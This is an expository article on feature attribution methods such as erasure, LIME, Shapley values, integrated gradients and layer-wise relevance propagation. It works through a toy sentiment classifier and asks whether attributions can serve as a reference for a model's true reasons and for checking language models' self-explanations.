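# Feature attribution as a reference for the true reasons behind a classifier's prediction

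## What an attribution is and what "true reasons" could mean

Feature attribution techniques are meant to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They assign each part of the input a number, and a large number should mean that the part mattered a lot to the output. Researchers built them because modern models are too large to understand by reading their parameters. A bank may have every parameter of its credit model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her application.

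Some researchers now also use feature attributions as a reference for checking the explanations that language models write for their own answers, or for training models to write better ones. Whether attributions are good enough for this depends partly on how the methods compute them and partly on what a model's "reasons" are.

### Classifiers, scores and explanations

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. In practice, it gives each class a number and predicts the class with the highest one. Features are the parts of the input that an explanation can score, such as the words of a text, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. The person who wants the explanation has some freedom in choosing the unit. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau,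 Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that common methods for images score whole patches of pixels, and methods for time series usually score stretches of time.

An attribution method explains a number called the model score. Usually this is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted, or that class's logit, the raw value from which the classifier computes the probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adds the condition that the class stays fixed when the input changes. If a classifier labels a review "negative" and someone then deletes a word, the model score of the edited review is still the probability of "negative", even if the classifier now predicts "positive".

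An attribution is the list of numbers that a method assigns to the features of one input to explain one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as a way of distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features. Features with positive numbers count towards the predicted class, and those with negative numbers count against it. The numbers apply only to that input, so the same word can get a different number in another sentence.

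*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) includes the example sentence "I hate waking up early". A sentiment classifier labels it "negative". The features are the five words, the model score is the probability of "negative", and an attribution might give "hate" 0.6 and the other four words values close to zero.

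If the classifier is a language model, one can also ask it which word mattered most. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) calls the reply a self-explanation, meaning an explanation that comes from the model that made the prediction. The reply might be the word "hate", a copy of the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or an edited sentence that should get the opposite label, such as "I love waking up early".

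The attribution and the self-explanation may both pick out "hate", but an attribution method calculates its numbers from the model's scores, gradients or internal values. A self-explanation is text generated by the same model, and it isn't guaranteed to match the process that produced the label. Madsen and colleagues note that the same weights produce both the label and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on that process. They also cite Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models are poor at modelling themselves.

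### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that much of the early literature conflated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents why the model made its prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce plausible explanations, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be faithful.

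The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no cue to distrust it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can produce a set of correct explanations to serve as labels.

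Human annotators' highlights don't solve this either, because annotators mark the words that *should* determine the prediction, and the model's prediction may depend on something else. One image classifier learned to recognise horse pictures by a copyright tag that appeared on them. A faithful explanation of its predictions has to identify the tag rather than the horse, which an annotator would mark. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats agreement with human highlights as a measure of plausibility. Of the kinds of highlight Sun compared, pairs of related phrases did best on most properties, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted text was removed.

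A subtler proposal is to measure whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg counter with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they follow the model more often when it is right and do better at their task. The highlights are therefore useful even though they are all false as an account of the model.

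Their other objection is that researchers argued about faithfulness mostly by counterexample. An explanation is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, but a scale of faithfulness still needs a definition of complete faithfulness, and the phrase "why the model made its prediction" doesn't provide one.

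### Three meanings of "the reasons"

A very small classifier makes the ambiguity easier to see. Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "boring". Let *a* stand for the presence of "dull" and *b* for the presence of "boring", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The score for "negative" is

s = 0.2 + 0.7(a + b − ab)

and the classifier predicts "negative" when s exceeds 0.5. With both words in the review, the bracket is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and s is 0.9. Either word alone also gives 0.9, and neither gives 0.2. The words are redundant: one is enough, and the other adds nothing.

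Ordinary text has no equivalent of values between 0 and 1, because a word is either there or not. But a neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and some attribution methods move those numbers gradually towards those of a blank. With both words half present, s is 0.725.

One way to explain why the classifier calls this review negative is to list the changes to the input that would alter the output. The label would change if both words were removed, but not if only one was. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people explanations like this for automated decisions. In its example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She can act on that, or contest it, without knowing how the system works internally. The paper is explicit that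 such statements describe how a decision depends on external facts, whereas "explanation" in the existing literature typically meant an attempt to convey the algorithm's internal logic. Several of these statements can be true of one decision, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This test compares the observer's predictions with the model's actual outputs instead of asking the observer to rate the explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges applies less strongly.

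Another kind of answer divides up the credit. The score is 0.2 without the two words and 0.9 with them, so the rise to divide between "dull" and "boring" is 0.7. The formula does not determine how much belongs to each word. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing the rise and a baseline, the input that stands for a feature's absence (here, the review without either word). The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's survey is that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each one defines importance through choices of this kind.

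The remaining candidate is the internal computation, the intermediate steps and representations through which the model arrived at its output. The toy classifier's expression a + b − ab equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so one program could add the two presences and subtract their overlap, while another could compute each word's absence, multiply the absences and subtract the result from 1. The programs take different steps but return the same s for every review, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

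Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Work towards explanatory faithfulness is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

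The gap also appears in real systems, including some designed to be transparent. Certain text classifiers consist of a selector, which picks out some words, and a predictor, which sees only those words and chooses the class. The selected words may still not be the reasons for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, noticed that the selector could make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for the other.

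To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate network to guess the classifier's decision from the positions of the selected words, with the words themselves hidden. For one such classifier, the guesses were right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% on news topics, where chance is 25%. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor reads the code. It does mean that someone can know exactly which words the predictor received and still be wrong about how they affected its decision. They concluded that the usual requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete", and restated it as an accurate account of causes within the model, adding that people must also be able to read that account correctly.

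Of these three meanings, an attribution directly addresses the division of credit, since its list of numbers is such a division. It can also carry some information about input changes. If a method gets its numbers by deleting one word at a time, each number is the measured effect of one deletion. But a list with one entry per word has no entry for deleting two words together, which is the only deletion that changes the label in the toy classifier. The list does not show internal steps, even if the method reads gradients or hidden layers, because the method still returns a set of numbers attached to the input.

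One can settle a question about input changes by running the model, and a question about internal steps, at least in principle, by examining its computation. But attributions measure credit, and a question about credit has no answer until someone picks a rule for assigning it.

### Why researchers want a stand-in

People use attributions as a reference because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. A researcher testing a translation system can compare its output with a professional translation, but *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) observes that no equivalent exists for explanations. The paper cites a count of roughly 300 papers that introduced new explanation methods, one in three of which offered only anecdotal evidence that their method worked.

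This lack is a practical problem because attribution methods contradict each other. Rawal and colleagues applied four of them to one positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes from patient records. SHAP, a method based on game theory, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients between a baseline and the input, both counted the patient's glucose level towards the diagnosis. But Integrated Gradients also counted body mass index towards it, while SHAP counted body mass index against it.

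A doctor could say whether body mass index should count for or against a prediction of diabetes, but that would be a fact about diabetes, and the question here is about the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the correct label in the world from the features that influence the model. They judge explanations only against the second group, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. This standard is hard to apply to real data because removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else, which can produce an input unlike any the model was trained on.

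So researchers rely on proxies. Sun explains that the decision process is not directly observable, and that each proxy rests on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues show that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Better tools for looking inside networks would help, but probably would not fully solve the problem. The toy classifier has no hidden parts, and its formula still does not contain a list of reasons until someone decides which of the three meanings to use.

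Attribution is an attractive proxy for a classifier's true reasons. A computer can produce an attribution for any prediction, right or wrong, without annotators, whose views on what the model should have noticed could influence the result. An attribution is also easy to compare with a self-explanation, since both can identify specific words. Doi and colleagues rely on this when they use an attribution method to pick the word that a language model should learn to name. They call the resulting explanations "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful ones are not available.

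## Methods that remove features: erasure, LIME and Shapley values

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered is to remove it and run the classifier again. Erasure, LIME and Shapley values all do this, but they differ in which combinations of features they remove and how they turn the resulting scores into one number per feature.

A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove. A text with n words has 2ⁿ possible masks, and testing each one takes a model call, which is one run of the classifier on one altered input. The toy classifier from the previous section has only two words to mask, so four calls cover every mask. The score is 0.9 with both words or either one, and 0.2 with neither. Each of the three methods starts from some or all of these four scores.

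### Erasing one feature at a time

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed one word at a time from sentences in a sentiment test. They measured S = −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a high S means the model finds that label surprising. A word's importance is the relative change in S:

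importance = (S without the word − S with the word) / S with the word

Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but their tables give a positive score when a removal hurts the prediction. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. They took such gaps as a sign that the LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words. Part of the gap may come from the division by S, which inflates scores when the model was already nearly certain.

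Scores can also be negative. Removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise, improved the LSTM's prediction, so the word scored −0.82. Li and colleagues used such cases to find words that mislead a model.

A simpler version of erasure, which suits the toy classifier, subtracts the model's score without a word from the score with it. For n words, this takes n + 1 calls to the model. Deleting either "dull" or "boring" leaves the score at 0.9, because the other word is enough to keep it there, so both words get 0. Both zeros correctly measure the effect of a single deletion, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither word mattered.

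Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. In the toy review, that set is "dull" and "boring". The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to do the search.

### LIME's linear fit

LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work on any classifier, so it needs no access to the classifier's parameters. To explain one prediction, LIME does the following:

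1. It picks at random how many words to keep and which ones, and repeats this N times.
2. It runs the classifier on each masked text z to get the model score f(z).
3. It gives each masked text a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear model g, which predicts the score from the presence or absence of each word, by making Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

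The coefficients of g are the attribution. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects at most K words with the Lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly 0, and then fits g using only those words.

LIME calls the classifier N times, however long the text is. With N = 5,000, explaining a prediction on a laptop in 2016 took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

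LIME can reveal flaws in a classifier that has high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

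On the toy classifier, a linear fit that gives all four masks equal weight assigns 0.35 to each word, with a constant of 0.375. The fit is rather poor, with an error of 0.175 on every mask, and it predicts 1.075 for the full review, which is impossible for a probability.

LIME doesn't use equal weights, though. Suppose the full review has weight 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty version 0.1. The coefficients drop to 0.14 each. As the weight of the empty version shrinks towards 0, so do the coefficients, and LIME ends up with the same answer as erasure. Only the choice of σ has changed, not the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the masked samples and showing users the result.

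### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the features, and the earnings v(S) are the model's score when only the features in the set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

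The toy review has two orders. If "dull" comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9 and gets 0.7, and "boring" then gets 0. If "boring" comes first, the credits swap. Each word therefore averages 0.35. For n features, the same average can be written as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

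The values add up to the score of the full input minus the score with every feature absent. This property, called completeness, doesn't guarantee that each share is right. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three other properties that, together with completeness, only Shapley values satisfy. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal credit, a feature that never contributes gets 0, and a feature's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each. These properties are defined in terms of v and may not match other definitions of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets credit while a relevant one gets 0.

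An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ masks, which is over a million for 20 words. One way out is to average over a random sample of orders, at n + 1 calls per order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found another. They showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if a mask that keeps k of the n features has the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

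where C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. LIME's own weights, which they call heuristic, do not have this effect. Their method, KernelSHAP, runs the regression on a sample of masks, and it needs fewer calls than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

The formula gives infinite weight to the full and empty masks, so the fitted line must pass through both scores exactly. On the toy classifier, the line starts at 0.2, and the two words share the 0.7 difference between the scores. By symmetry, each word gets 0.35.

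The Shapley values match the equally weighted fit here only because there are two features. If the toy classifier also accepted "tedious" as a substitute for either word, the three Shapley values would be 0.233 each and still add up to 0.7, but the equally weighted fit would give 0.175 each, or 0.525 in total.

| Method | "dull" | "boring" | What the number measures | Model calls for n features |
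|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | Fall in the score when only this word goes | n + 1 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 | Coefficient in the best additive approximation over all masks | 2ⁿ, or a sample |
| Linear fit, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | The same, mostly for masks near the full review | 2ⁿ, or a sample (LIME's N) |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.35 | Average rise when words arrive in random order | 2ⁿ, or a sample |

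The erasure score shows that cutting the word "boring" would not change the prediction for this review. The Shapley values divide the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 between the words, but they don't show what cutting one word would do. They would also be 0.35 each for a classifier that simply added 0.35 for each word, where cutting one word would lower the score to 0.55.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

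Most models can't take an input with a gap in it, so something has to replace the "absent" word, which so far has been treated as gone.

One way to remove a word from a text is to delete it, which shifts every later word. Another is to replace it with a placeholder, which keeps the other words in position. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used the padding token, which normally fills unused space in a batch of texts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) left the words in place and blocked the rest of the model from attending to them. For images, LIME removes a patch by painting it grey.

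In tabular data, the simplest substitute for a removed value is a fixed baseline, such as zero or the column's average. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as efficient but highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. For example, a credit model is likely to treat an income of £0 as information about the applicant rather than as a missing entry.

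The alternative is to draw replacement values from the data many times and average the model scores. There are two main ways to do it. A marginal draw takes the missing values from other records, regardless of the values that are still present:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the whole dataset

A conditional draw takes them only from records that agree with the present values:

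v(S) = average of f(X) over records in which X_S = x_S

If the pregnancy column is present and its value is "yes", marginal draws will sometimes fill in "male" for sex, but conditional draws will not. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by drawing the removed features from their conditional distribution given the features that are kept. This distribution is hard to compute, so KernelSHAP assumes that the features are independent and draws from the marginal distribution instead. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the algorithm therefore computes a different quantity from the one Lundberg and Lee defined.

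### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny example to show how much this matters. A table has two columns that contain only 0s and 1s. The columns always agree, and each is 1 half of the time. The model outputs the value of column A and ignores column B. For an input with 1 in both columns, the two kinds of draw give these values of v:

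| Columns present | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of B | 0 | 0.25 |

With conditional draws, knowing B is enough to know A, so B gets half of the credit although the model never uses it. The conditional scores have the same pattern as those of the toy film classifier. An equal split under conditional draws therefore doesn't show whether a model uses both features or only one of two closely correlated features.

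Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal draws are right in principle as well as convenient. The method explains a program, and the program's inputs cause its output. Setting input A by hand does not change input B, however the two are related in the world, so the remaining inputs should keep their ordinary distribution. They wrote partly to dissuade others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

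Kumar and colleagues see a dilemma. Marginal draws avoid giving credit to unused features, but they run the model on combinations that never occur, such as A = 1 with B = 0 in the example above. The model has learned little about such off-distribution inputs, yet its behaviour on them affects the explanation.

Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs but need a model of how every set of features relates to the rest. They also make the result depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the example gains a third column that copies the other two and that the model also ignores, A's share falls from 0.25 to 0.167. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different results.

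Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that both definitions are useful and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed up to ten of each hypothetical applicant's features to their average values, in order of Shapley value. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is unsurprising because the model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

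Their other experiment favoured conditional draws. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, to predict the response. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. A biologist would want that, but a ranking that credits inputs the model does not use describes the genes rather than the model.

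*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes filling in the missing features according to how features causally affect one another in the world. The results equal the marginal values when two features are correlated only because of a common cause, and the conditional values when each influences the other. The analyst needs to know the causal structure to use this method, whereas Janzing and colleagues had deliberately made that structure irrelevant by looking only at the program's inputs.

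The marginal definition seems the better choice for a reference to a classifier's own reasons. Chen and colleagues also recommend it when the goal is to explain the model itself. Its main drawback is that it uses off-distribution inputs, which can mislead anyone who relies on the scores.

The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in their definition of absence, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version made participants' decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, though explanations made participants more confident. These results are little help in judging which version is most faithful, but they suggest that users' decisions won't reveal a poor choice.

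### Scaling up to language models with long inputs

A language model may receive thousands of words, so even erasure becomes slow. When the output is a paragraph instead of a class, Liaw and colleagues and Admoni and colleagues both alter the prompt and measure the log-probability of the model's original response, which serves as the model score.

Scoring larger pieces of text is an easy way to reduce computation. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) divides the prompt into meaningful segments and computes Shapley values from a sample of their combinations. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up erasure by scoring groups of passages first, then single passages within only the highest-scoring groups. For long prompts, the speed-up approaches the number of passages per group. Reusing stored computations for the text before each deletion also halves the computation.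 *AttriBoT* can also run a smaller model in place of the large one, although the scores then describe the smaller model.

Erasure can miss the answer to a question when the search is by groups and two groups both contain it. Deleting either one doesn't change the output, so the search may discard both. *TracLLM* (2025), which narrows down a long text layer by layer, proves that Shapley values avoid this. When any one of several passages is enough to produce the output, each comes first in some order and gets full credit there, so its average credit is above 0. The proof applies to exact values, and an estimate from a small sample of orders could still miss a passage.

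Other work tries to use fewer masks. ContextCite, a relative of LIME, fits a sparse linear model to the results of masking sentences. *Tokengeist* (2026) ran it with 64 model calls on conversations that had a median of 77 sentences. At that length there are more unknown coefficients than measurements, so the fit has a unique answer only under the assumption that most sentences have no effect. ContextCite still used 64 times as many calls as the attention-based scores that *Tokengeist* compared it with.

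Liaw and colleagues proved in November 2026 that, under one assumption, the number of calls for erasure need not grow with the length of the prompt. They let each piece be removed to a degree between 0 and 1, measure how the score responds when many pieces are slightly removed at once, and extrapolate to the full removal of each piece. For an error of about ε, this takes on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary one because it includes derivatives. The assumption is that the higher-order terms of the extrapolation shrink quickly, as they did in a test with a small Llama model and 12 passages. They note that plain erasure may be faster with so few passages. The method estimates the ordinary erasure scores, so redundant passages would still get values near 0.

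Shapley values still take more computation. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new mask based on the scores so far, instead of fixing the sampling plan in advance. It also runs every mask together with its opposite, which keeps what the first removed and removes what it kept, because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. The method takes less total computing time than the best fixed plans once a model call takes a tenth of a second, provided that a few thousand calls are enough to explain one prediction.

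A list with one number per word cannot show the effects of combinations, however many times the model is called. *SPEX* (2025) runs the model on a structured set of masks and searches the results for groups of words that have a joint effect. In the toy classifier, it would look for the term −0.7ab, which represents the overlap between the two words. With 100 features, this takes about 20,000 calls. Butler and colleagues reduced the number of calls about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too, and that decision trees are good at learning such patterns.

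They then tested how well each kind of explanation predicts the model's output on new masks. An additive fit stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while their own kept improving. They excluded SHAP from the comparison because earlier work had found that its predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. The three-word version of the toy classifier shows how this can happen, because Shapley values predict a score of 0.43 when one word is present and the true score is 0.9.

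Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the model score comes from freshly generated text, the same mask can get two different scores, and the Shapley values may no longer add up to the total. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that storing and reusing the first output for each mask restores the guarantee that they do, though it can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging over repeated outputs reduces the noise but does not restore the exact sum.

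In some training experiments, researchers have already chosen the reference method for its speed. Admoni and colleagues consider SHAP rigorous but slow, and report that earlier work using SHAP to compare answers with explanations covered only about 100 examples. To build a dataset of more than 85,000 model decisions, they used LIME with 500 masks per attribution and a gradient-based method.

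## Methods that read gradients, relevance and attention

Erasure, LIME and Shapley values use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A neural network is a chain of known arithmetic operations, so anyone who has its weights can also trace the calculation backwards from the score to the input, or read its intermediate values. This usually takes much less computation than masking. Most of the methods below need one forward and one backward run of the model, and even for the slowest, the number of runs does not depend on the number of features.

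### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the coefficients w₁ and w₂. In a neural network, the gradients vary with the input, and one backward pass computes them for all features.

A feature's contribution to the score depends on its value as well as on the rate of change. In a linear model, a feature with a large coefficient adds nothing if its value is 0, so people who work with these models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. Gradient times input does the same with a neural network's gradients. The products add up to the score in a linear model with no constant term, but generally don't in other models.

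For the toy classifier, s = 0.2 + 0.7(a + b − ab), the gradients are

∂s/∂a = 0.7(1 − b) and ∂s/∂b = 0.7(1 − a)

When "dull" and "boring" are both present, a = b = 1 and both gradients are 0, so gradient times input is also 0. The score is saturated because "boring" alone already raises it to its maximum, and a slight change to "dull" makes no difference. In a review with only "dull", the gradient for "dull" would be 0.7.

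Erasure also gave two zeros here, but saturation can make gradients misleading in cases that erasure handles well. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the whole rise. Erasure would show this, because setting x back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

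### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients on the way to the input, where the score may still be rising. The method takes a baseline x′, draws a straight line from it to the input x, averages each feature's gradient along the line, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

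In the toy classifier, let the baseline be (0, 0), the review without either word. At a fraction t of the way along the line, a and b both equal t, so the gradient for either word is 0.7(1 − t). It falls from 0.7 at the baseline to 0 at the full review. For "dull", this gives

IG = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 0.7(1 − t) dt = 0.7 × (1 − ½) = 0.35

"Boring" gets 0.35 by the same calculation. The two add up to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change in the output.

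The Shapley values for this review were also 0.35 each, but they come from paths that add one whole word at a time, and they can differ from integrated gradients. Suppose the score is the smaller of two numbers, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they also argue that only the straight-line path meets a few reasonable conditions. Others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supplied new sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

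The baseline matters at least as much as the path. If the baseline is (1, 0), a review that already contains "dull", both words get 0, because the value for "dull" stays at 1 and the gradient for "boring" is 0 along the whole path. This is correct for that comparison, since the score is 0.9 at both ends.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The baseline must also lack signal because someone can alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but traces of the picture would still show up in the attribution. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black matches the baseline, so its attribution is 0 even if the model relies on its being dark. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" partly because black pixels are themselves features.

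In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. On the toy classifier, their formula gives each word 0.35 × (m − 1)/m, which is 0.3325 with 20 points and 0.3488 with 300. With one point it is 0, because that point is the full review and the method becomes gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in score, and to add points if they don't. This check catches arithmetic errors, but it can't show whether the baseline was sensible.

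### Why text models integrate over embeddings

A language model receives each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as its number in a vocabulary list, and a point halfway between entries 90 and 512 has no meaning. The path for a text model therefore runs through embeddings, which can change smoothly. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that the model's first layer uses to replace the tokens.

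Layer integrated gradients attributes the score to the output of a chosen layer, here the embedding layer. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derives the formula for an intermediate layer from the fact that integrated gradients are an integral along a curve. Each number in a word's embedding gets its own attribution, and adding these up gives one score for the word without changing the total attribution.

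The usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros, which does not correspond to any real text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit an unimportant word has an embedding of zero. The points between this baseline and the real sentence generally don't correspond to any text either. The attribution therefore depends partly on how the model handles off-distribution inputs, a problem that marginal Shapley values also have.

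The results can still be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The attributions picked out "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, which is sensible, and "charles" as a sign of a yes/no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the score itself back through the network. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The basic rule is

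Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢWᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖWₖⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

where xᵢ is the output of neuron i, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constant terms and ε absorb (*Playing the network backward*, 2026). Conservation doesn't determine how the relevance is split, since a rule that assigned all 8 units to the first input would also conserve the total. Variants of LRP split relevance differently, for example by favouring positive contributions, and so produce different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey point out that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input when the network has no constant terms and uses only ReLUs, units that replace negative values with 0.

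Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs extra rules for the attention layers in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attention layer updates each token with a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from the tokens. To get the weights, it compares the token's "query" vector with a "key" vector from each token it can draw on, then uses a function called softmax to turn the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. The basic LRP rule is for fixed weights multiplied by changing inputs, but in attention the model computes both the weights and the value vectors anew for every text.

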